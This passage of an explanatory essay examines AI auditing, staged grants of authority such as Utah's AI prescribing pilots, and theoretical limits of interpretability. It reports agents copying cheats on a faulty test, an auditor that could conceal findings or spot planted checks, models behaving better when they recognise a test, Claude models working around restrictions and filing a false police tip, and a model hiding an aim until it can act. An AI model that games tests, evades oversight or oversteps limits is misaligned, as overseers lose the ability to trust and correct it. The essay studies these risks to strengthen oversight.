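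The experiment most relevant to AI auditing added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left the working methods visible to other agents. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, almost always labeled as rejected, 59 went on to cheat themselves.

When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before approval than after it. With a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it had been accepted. An institution that relies on being able to revoke an approval should therefore not assume that revoking it undoes its effects.

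In larger networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But the cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

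The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that this ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study shows that tests of a single agent can badly underestimate how often the same model breaks a rule when it works among other agents. It does not show that AI auditors would cover for one another, because the agents that cheated were doing the work, not auditing it. Developers who want independent checks from several auditing agents would still be wise to keep them from reading one another's conclusions. The study also illustrates how hard it is to avoid delegation, since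 Vaid used language models to confirm which submissions were cheats.

### When the delegate knows more

Economists and organisation theorists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who performs it the agent. The principal usually delegates because the agent knows more, which also makes the agent harder to supervise. Mateescu describes this as a trade-off between expertise and control.

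Suppose the bank asks an AI auditor to examine its payment model, and the auditor reports no exceptions. The bank would get the same report whether there were none, the auditor missed the thief's account, or the auditor found the account and concealed it. The bank could plant an exception and see whether the auditor finds it, much as Anthropic's AuditBench tests auditing agents on 56 models with implanted behaviours. This would catch an incompetent auditor, but a dishonest one that recognised the planted exception could report it and still conceal the real one.

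A principal who doubts a human expert can consult other experts. Hardwig worried little about bias among peers because he expected them to detect it in one another. If an AI auditor becomes more capable than any person at this work, its only peers will be other AI systems, which may share its errors or its aims. Accountability is also harder to arrange. A surgeon has a career and a reputation to lose, but nobody knows whether a comparable threat would make an AI auditor more careful. *The Open Box Fallacy* therefore assigns responsibility to a named institution and never to the model. This gives the institution a reason to choose its auditor well but does not make it better able to judge the auditor.

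Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation to AI. Users should authorise it explicitly, limit its scope, be able to follow what the system did and why, be able to contest the result, and keep the practical skills they need to supervise it. To follow what a system did, users need to know which actions it took, on whose authority and for what purpose, but they don't need to understand its internals. That information would expose an unauthorised payment, but probably not something an auditor chose to leave out.

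The condition about skills is easy to neglect because people who delegate a task gradually lose the ability to judge whether it was done well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI review cannot replace human understanding without proof that the review is adequate. As a remedy, it proposes that auditors call AI researchers to a meeting, at short notice to prevent cramming, and question them about their work without letting them use AI tools to answer.

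Such meetings would take time that developers hope to save by using AI, and they would work only for systems that people can still understand. But without people who understand the work, the power to withdraw trust loses much of its value. A bank that no longer employs anyone who can examine the payment model can dismiss its AI auditor, but it will have no better way of judging the replacement.

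## The case for granting authority in stages

A bank that cannot judge its AI auditor can still limit what its payment model may do. A clerk could confirm every decision for the first few months and then check only a sample. Once the model had made few enough mistakes, the bank could let it act alone. People who favour this approach, called staged authority, try to keep a system's early mistakes small and correctable while they learn how it behaves, and do not expect to prove in advance that it is safe.

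### How stages work

The system starts with a narrow task under close supervision. Before it starts, the people in charge decide what evidence would justify giving it more authority, because if they set the threshold after seeing the results, they could make it fit. They also keep the power to return the system to an earlier stage.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, who have ties to the New York company healthPrecision, describe a three-level version for medicine in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026). At the first level, the AI only compares the output of a conventional rule-based program with the patient's record and flags anything that looks wrong. At the second, it may also recommend changes and help draft messages to clinicians, but a person reviews everything it produces. At the third and final level, it may act directly in a few clearly defined situations,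 still under supervision.

Zabolotnii and colleagues consider it dangerous in medicine to treat autonomy as the natural next step once a model performs well, as developers often do. They would ask what the system should be allowed to do given the evidence so far, instead of giving it a general rating of trust.

People can grant a model authority in stages without knowing how it reaches its decisions, as long as someone can tell whether those decisions are right. Zabolotnii and colleagues do want clinicians to be able to trace important recommendations to the data and mechanisms behind them, but they rely largely on the rule-based program for this rather than on explaining the language model's internals.

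Monitoring requires someone to notice errors, judge how serious they are and act before they accumulate, even as the system takes on more cases. A model that raises too many false alarms will overwhelm its reviewers. Zabolotnii and colleagues therefore propose passing cases through cheap models first, then better ones, and sending people only the cases that are high-risk or unresolved. This saves doctors' time, but it makes the cheap models part of the safety system. If the first model wrongly treats a case as routine, a person may never see it.

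### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians would review the AI's work in three stages. Ordinarily only a licensed clinician may prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

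The task is narrow. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses from a short list of approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It cannot prescribe oral medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must also block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and patients keep their right to sue.

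The company's plan, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), is as follows.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
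| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews 10 per cent each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral | None given |

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third, but the state and the company both describe the final sample as monthly. The interval determines how long a wrong prescription can go unnoticed.

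To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires the system to have blocked every case it should have. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage, however much time has passed. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

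None of these conditions requires anyone to explain the model. A physician can judge from the same photographs and answers whether the prescription is sensible, and the short list of treatments limits the harm a wrong prescription can do. If either safeguard were missing, the pilot would be much harder to supervise.

### What the thresholds measure

The 95 per cent threshold is not very demanding. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases, so the company only has to repeat that result. The first stage is also small. If each of the 100 patients receives one prescription, the system can pass with up to five disagreements, and a system with a true agreement rate of 92 per cent would still have about an 18 per cent chance of passing.

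Agreement with physicians is also only a proxy for being right. In the first stage, physicians approve recommendations the AI has already made, and Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrated confident, well-written answers. Having two physicians review each case independently protects better against one being careless than against both being swayed by the same recommendation.

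A related pilot, run by the company Legion Health, has stricter thresholds for the easier task of using AI to renew existing psychiatric prescriptions, such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Nolla's threshold may be looser because doctors have more room to differ over which treatment to start than over whether to renew one. In early results from a third pilot, run by the company Doctronic, the State of Utah found that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Once a system reaches that point, a higher agreement rate reflects how well the system matches particular reviewers more than how well patients do.

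Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the system benefited patients, because it had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases.

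In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend this pilot because they worried that the AI would authorise renewals without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). This is a good defence of the first phase, but it does not settle whether the system should ever move beyond that phase.

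Originally the pilot could advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, so a long run of blood pressure renewals might have helped to qualify the system for asthma medicines. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is an improvement because AI can perform well on one task and poorly on a similar one.

Utah can waive only its own rules. In the ASCO AI in Oncology article, law professor Sara Gerke asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began. Three months earlier, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) had reported that the agency did not plan to intervene in Utah's renewal programme. In practice, then, most of the oversight comes from the state's own checks.

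### Staged release of frontier models

Unlike Nolla's system, a general-purpose model has no short list of possible outputs, so developers tend to limit who may use it or where it may run.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

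A restricted release gives defenders time to repair their software. It is less useful for testing whether the model is safe to release to the public, because organisations securing their own systems have little reason to attack the model's safeguards, while some members of the public will try to. The case for the wider release therefore had to rest largely on the new safeguards.

OpenAI's stages begin earlier. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Developers support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. During training, the most advanced models have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of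 its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

There is some evidence that such reviews can stop a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. But OpenAI sets these standards and decides whether a model has met them, whereas Nolla needs the state's written approval. If a developer keeps submitting new models to the same tests, a bad model is also more likely to pass eventually, as in the earlier calculation of repeated attempts.

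Amodei would extend the idea to AI research itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A stage makes sense here because a flawed model that helps design its successor might pass on the flaw before anyone finds it. The proposed legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

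A waiting period is a weaker condition than Utah's because it can end even if the evidence is poor. Its value depends on what evaluators can find in 60 to 90 days and whether they can extend the wait if they find a problem.

### Whether good conduct carries over

Each new stage removes some of the supervision that was in place when people gathered the evidence for it. Suppose the bank has a clerk confirm every large payment before the model releases it, and decides to stop after a year without a loss. The thief who knows about the exception for one account can wait until the clerk is gone. The same model then receives different payments, because the thief has responded to the change in supervision.

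A language model might also respond to the change itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, and a model could similarly recognise a reviewer, for example from instructions that mention one. A change of setting can matter even if nobody intends it as a new stage. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that approved an agent to work alone and then put it in a team would be giving it a new task without new evidence about its behaviour.

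Nolla's second stage deals with part of this problem. The AI issues real prescriptions without a physician's approval, but a physician reviews every one soon afterwards. This lets the state see how the system performs without prior approval before it stops requiring a review of every prescription. The same arrangement would help catch a change in a language model's behaviour, provided the model could not detect that a review was coming. Later review works only when people can correct the mistakes they find, for example by telling a patient to stop using a cream. A bank may not be able to recover money that has left the country.

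Developers can sometimes reverse a release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users received answers that were too flattering. *The Open Box Fallacy* mentions this case as a failure of evaluation. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own computers. If it had published the parameters, people could have kept using their own copies. Even a complete withdrawal does not undo what users have already done on the model's advice.

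### How thin monitoring can be

Being able to return a system to an earlier stage is useful only if someone notices a reason to do so. *The Open Box Fallacy* cites a review of the documents for 692 AI medical devices approved by the FDA. The documents for only 62 of them (9.0 per cent) included a prospective post-market study, which is planned in advance to follow how a device performs in use. Manufacturers may monitor the other 630 devices without mentioning it in these documents, but a hospital deciding how far to trust a device can't take account of monitoring it doesn't know about.

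Even planned monitoring can miss many errors. If Nolla's system issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing all 10. Reviewers would probably find at least one and could then look for others like it, but on average nine of the ten would fall outside the sample. Physicians would see those nine only if the patient reported a side effect or the system referred the case.

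Regulators also depend on the companies for much of their information. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, says the monthly reports include how many patients a company has served and any outcomes it has observed. The office says that it verifies the key figures and that independent auditors review records of the system's decisions. These checks matter because the company's plans depend on a good result. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to offer the system to patients from the age of 13.

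An incident at Anthropic shows that detection can be slow even inside a leading developer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

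The harm was small, but the delay is worrying because developers should be watching closely during evaluation. The delay was also about as long as the shorter waiting period in Amodei's proposal, so a problem that took as long to surface might appear only as that period ended. Utah's 24-hour reporting rule and OpenAI's 35-second halt would not have helped while nobody knew anything had happened. *The Open Box Fallacy* suggests judging an institution's readiness to withdraw a system partly by how long it takes to act after a threshold is crossed. An institution should also measure how long it takes to discover the crossing, perhaps by staging harmless incidents.

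### Withholding authority where no stage can be verified

If good conduct in the early stages is poor evidence of good conduct in the later ones, and failure in the later stages would be irreversible, it may be better not to grant the authority at all. Bloomfield and Rushby provide much of the argument for this view but do not call for a general ban.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe several ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can prevent faults, but this requires a thorough understanding of the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. Engineers can also build guards that catch errors, if they can state exactly what counts as an error. Finally, they can accept some failures and recover from them. Bloomfield and Rushby think this suits new technologies where some learning by doing is acceptable, but doesn't directly apply where the risks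 are existential or irreversible.

A general-purpose model capable of irreversible harm would fall outside all of these. Nobody understands it well enough to prevent faults, its requirements are too broad to state exactly, and its worst failures would be too harmful to learn from by trial and error. Someone who accepts these premises has no sound basis for giving the model authority. This conclusion is close to the first of Nanda's options for superintelligence, which is not to build it.

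The main reply is that refusing authority has drawbacks too, and makes it harder to gather the evidence that could justify a different decision. The Utah office points out that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. It excludes emergency care and controlled substances from its current prescribing pilots, but it does not permanently rule out any use, and it asks for stronger evidence as the risk rises. Bloomfield and Rushby would also use recovery methods to watch for near misses in systems whose failures would be too dangerous to learn from, so that people could impose controls before the systems reached a critical stage. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, would let development continue under the controls he proposes.

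This reply is convincing for prescriptions. A wrong acne treatment for the ninetieth patient looks much like a wrong one for the nine-thousandth, so early mistakes are a reasonable guide to later ones. The reply is much less convincing for a model that might behave well until it had an opportunity to do lasting harm, because it would produce no near misses in the early stages. To justify giving that model more authority, its developers would need a way to detect a hidden aim before the model acted on it. Staged authority would then require far more from interpretability than it does in Utah.

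## Whether a full explanation is possible in principle

Before giving more authority to a model that might have a hidden aim, a developer may want something close to a full explanation of it. Several theorems seem to rule this out, but most of them prove only that no general method can explain every possible network, whereas the developer needs to explain just one.

### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the time needed to solve it grows with its size, *n*. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that meet this standard. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. A standard example is satisfiability,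 or SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Checking one set of values is quick, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible sets.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. An algorithm may still be fast on most cases that arise in practice.

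### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions someone might ask about a single decision, such as a refused loan. The models they considered take a list of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. A decision diagram, a generalised decision tree, tests one input at a time. A perceptron adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A multilayer perceptron has several layers of similar units and is the simplest kind of deep neural network.

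| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any *k* or fewer inputs guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

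A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because they would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting a formula's solutions.

Neural networks do badly here partly because they can compute logical formulas. If inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1, and one that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) swaps 0 and 1. With enough such neurons, anyone can build a logical formula into a network. In the invented payment model, for example, the exception could cover every account number that satisfies some complicated formula. An auditor who had all the parameters would still have to solve the formula to find such a number.

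The table also qualifies Rudin's case for readable models. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree, so people may be able to read a model line by line and still have no fast way to find the shortest explanation for its decision.

### Finding a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked similar questions about a network's internal parts. They studied multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a part. The results are also relevant to language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

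| Question about a network | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Can some set of at most *u* neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would ablating some set of at most *u* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does some set of at most *k* neurons overlap every circuit that reproduces the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
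| How many circuits reproduce the output? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one given set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial | Open |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial | Open |

Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm for the first three questions can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is as close to the minimum, in percentage terms, as the user likes. This remains true for shallow networks, and for algorithms that use randomness or may fail on a few cases.

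The question about survival is tractable for one input if the set of suspect neurons is small. The last question in the table is easy for one input because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not. Removing neurons in a fixed order must therefore break the output at some point, and a binary search finds such a point in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit that remains just before the break needs the next neuron to be removed, but it may also contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons.

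Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why popular automatic methods give mixed results. Those methods run in polynomial time, so they probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but they are well suited to finding circuits that include some unnecessary parts.

None of these results rules out an explanation, because the whole network is always a circuit that reproduces its own output. Finding a small circuit is hard, and so is confirming that a proposed circuit is right for every input. A researcher can check one input by running the circuit, but a claim about all inputs requires showing that the circuit and the network never disagree. This extra difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it.

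### Worst cases and trained networks

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to explain than one designed to be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is fairly weak, since a better method might find structure that current ones miss. Developers can also try to create such structure, as Gao and colleagues did by training with sparse weights.

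Several of the one-input problems are NP-complete, so researchers can also translate them into SAT and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice. They cannot use the same translation to find a circuit that works on every input.

Small changes to a question can also make it tractable. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies which input features are enough to determine a model's predictions with a given probability. For a single prediction by a neural network, even finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed is NP-hard. If the researcher instead averages over all the predictions on a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find such a set in polynomial time, and can also find one within a constant factor of the smallest. An explanation for a whole dataset is therefore easier to compute than an explanation for one case. Adolfi and colleagues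 found the reverse for circuits that must work on every possible input. But an auditor can't learn anything about a payment outside the dataset from an average over the dataset.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The results of Barceló and colleagues and of Adolfi and colleagues are not stated under this hypothesis. Their NP-hardness results matter in practice as long as P and NP differ, which is an open question.

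After the refutation, it is no longer safe to read "NP-hard" in these results as "needs exponential time", although the time still outgrows every polynomial if P and NP differ. The finding that shallow networks are no easier also depends on a separate assumption, that certain problems (the W[1]-hard ones) have no algorithm whose explosive growth comes only from a small quantity such as depth. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removes a reason to believe the assumption but does not show that it is false.

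### Rice's theorem

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however long it runs, can solve every case of it. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that any yes-or-no question about the set of inputs a program accepts is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it accepts at least one input.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) apply the theorem to reverse engineering, with the brain in mind. They define reverse engineering by what it enables a person to do. Given a full description of a network and a collection of target behaviours, an agent must produce a program of limited length that takes any of these targets and outputs the smallest set of interventions that would make the network behave that way.

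Their proof supposes that an agent could do this for every network. The agent could then work out how many interventions a given network needs to produce a target behaviour. An answer of zero would mean that the network already behaves that way, so the agent would have settled a question that Rice's theorem shows no algorithm can settle for every network. The result holds even if the program can be any length. In a variant, Gurushankar and Grover show that no algorithm can always tell whether a particular node will ever become active.

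These results depend on nodes that can hold infinitely many values, which let the networks carry out any computation that a program can. Gurushankar and Grover also prove that if each node can hold only finitely many values, the network is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, and their problem becomes decidable. Real networks are finite in this way, because a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. A language model also reads a limited amount of text at once, so an algorithm could in theory try every input. But for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads 1,000 at a time, the number of full-length inputs has about 4,700 digits, so an auditor could not try them all in practice.

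The theorem is more relevant to a model that can write and run programs. No method can predict what every such program will do if the programs have unlimited memory. A developer can still avoid the problem by letting the model run only programs whose behaviour someone has checked.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when researchers find an explanation that passes their tests, it may not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network that shows how this happens. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

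- Part 1 outputs *x*₂.
- Parts 2 and 3 both output *x*₁.
- Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network always outputs *x*₂.

Part 1 alone gives the same result. So does part 2 with part 4, because *x*₂ can be recovered from *x*₁ and whether the inputs differ. Either copy of *x*₁ works with either copy of the comparison, which makes four such pairs. In all, five circuits match the network on every input, and removing any part of one would break the match. They describe different algorithms, since part 1 copies *x*₂ while the pairs compute it from *x*₁ and the comparison.

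All five circuits also pass the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, because ablating any of a circuit's parts in both the circuit and the network leaves their outputs equal. They would all fail a stricter test that required a circuit to predict the effect of every ablation, because each leaves out at least three parts whose ablation changes the network's output. The only circuits that would pass contain all of the first five parts, so they are hardly simpler than the network.

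In 2025 researchers tested whether a trained network can have more than one valid explanation. They used multilayer perceptrons that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. When they isolated circuits and then interpreted them, they found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour, and single circuits with several valid interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms fitted, and that one algorithm could fit in several places.

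Similar ambiguity exists outside these tiny networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can obtain several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis. The ambiguity is partly due to the tests. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by the formal definitions of Wang and colleagues while a smaller circuit also meets all three. Removing components even makes some incomplete circuits complete.

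A full explanation need not be unique if the alternatives make the same predictions about every input and intervention that matters. Researchers can treat such explanations as equivalent for practical purposes, much as programmers regard two versions of a program as the same if they differ only in the names of variables. In the payment model, "A detects large amounts" and "B detects large amounts" both fit the 200 test payments but make different predictions about the thief's account, so grouping them because they fit the tests would hide an important difference.

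### When the mapping does the work

Researchers who begin with an algorithm often use a framework called causal abstraction. They look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables under which changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. Suppose the proposed algorithm for the payment model has one variable, which records whether the amount is large. A researcher runs the model on a small payment, replaces the activations that supposedly represent this variable with those from a large payment, and checks whether the model now outputs "hold". The mapping's score is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

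Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information about the input.
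- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the steps of the algorithm in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The first assumption holds for text, and the next two seem to hold approximately for language models. The theorem works because every layer contains the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and set the activations to values that produce the required output, even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

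Sutter and colleagues also showed that mappings of this kind can be learned in practice. They trained small networks to classify two pairs of items by whether both pairs matched or neither did. A flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random parameters. With simpler, linear mappings, scores fell in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results, but with flexible mappings there was no such fall.

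They then tested the Pythia family of language models on the task from Wang and colleagues' study, completing a sentence that contains two names. An algorithm that checks the order of the names mapped perfectly onto untrained models of every size. It also mapped, though imperfectly, onto the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. A researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that these models were using the algorithm, even though they could not carry it out.

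One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. For the largest Pythia model studied, the scores of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that they reflected something real. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify this preference, and there is good evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss those features, but the test proves nothing if every mapping is allowed.

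Testing the mapping on new inputs is a more promising remedy. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data, so a mapping that works well on new inputs is better evidence about the network.

### Whether a short description exists

Even if researchers solve all these problems of method, a model might have no short explanation. Arguments for this view often draw on biology and the study of complex systems. Evolution doesn't plan a job for each part, as engineers do when they design a radio, and one gene may affect many traits. Training, like evolution, produces parts that have several uses and can back one another up. For some complex systems, simulating every step may be the only way to find out what will happen. The AI Frontiers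 article discussed earlier applies this reasoning to language models.

Information theory makes the idea more precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data. There are 2*ⁿ* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2*ⁿ*⁻⁹ programs that are at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than 1 string in 500 can be compressed by 10 bits or more. Gurushankar and Grover mean this kind of compression when they describe reverse engineering as faithful summarisation.

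The counting argument doesn't show that a trained model's parameters are incompressible, because they are not a random string. But some of what the model has learned may be incompressible. If a model has memorised the birth dates of a million people born over a century, no rule generates the dates, and a complete description must include about 15 million bits just to list them. A short account could still describe how the model stores and retrieves a date. The exception in the payment model is similar, because an auditor couldn't work out from any general principle which account number it covers.

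The irreducibility argument is strongest against an explanation that a person could hold in mind. A computer can search a list far too long for anyone to read. A short account of the mechanism and a long, searchable list of contents might be enough for verification, if someone could extract the whole list.

A network can also be compressed into a very short description that explains nothing about how it works. For example, if a small network is trained on automatically generated examples, the training program and the random numbers it used are enough to describe all the network's parameters exactly.

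Failure to find a short explanation of a system is weak evidence that none exists. Gurushankar and Grover recount how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to an early microprocessor, the MOS 6502, while it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games. The techniques did not produce a satisfactory understanding of the chip, and Jonas and Kording doubted that more data would help. Yet the chip does have a compact explanation, because engineers designed it from adders, memory and other standard units. Researchers who fail to explain a language model may likewise have missed structure that exists, or the model may have no such structure. They cannot find out by calculating the model's Kolmogorov complexity, because no algorithm can compute it for every string.

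### Circuits with provable guarantees

For small networks, researchers can now prove some of what they previously had to infer from samples. Hadad and colleagues pair a proposed circuit with the full network so that both receive the same input. They use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one.

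They tried this on four standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. When they chose circuits by testing sampled inputs, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful throughout the surrounding region. All the circuits they built with the verifier stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger. On one dataset of small photographs, the average rose from 16.5 to 19.2 filters, the units that detect local patterns in an image. But finding each circuit with the verifier took almost 50 minutes on average, instead of a fraction of a second.

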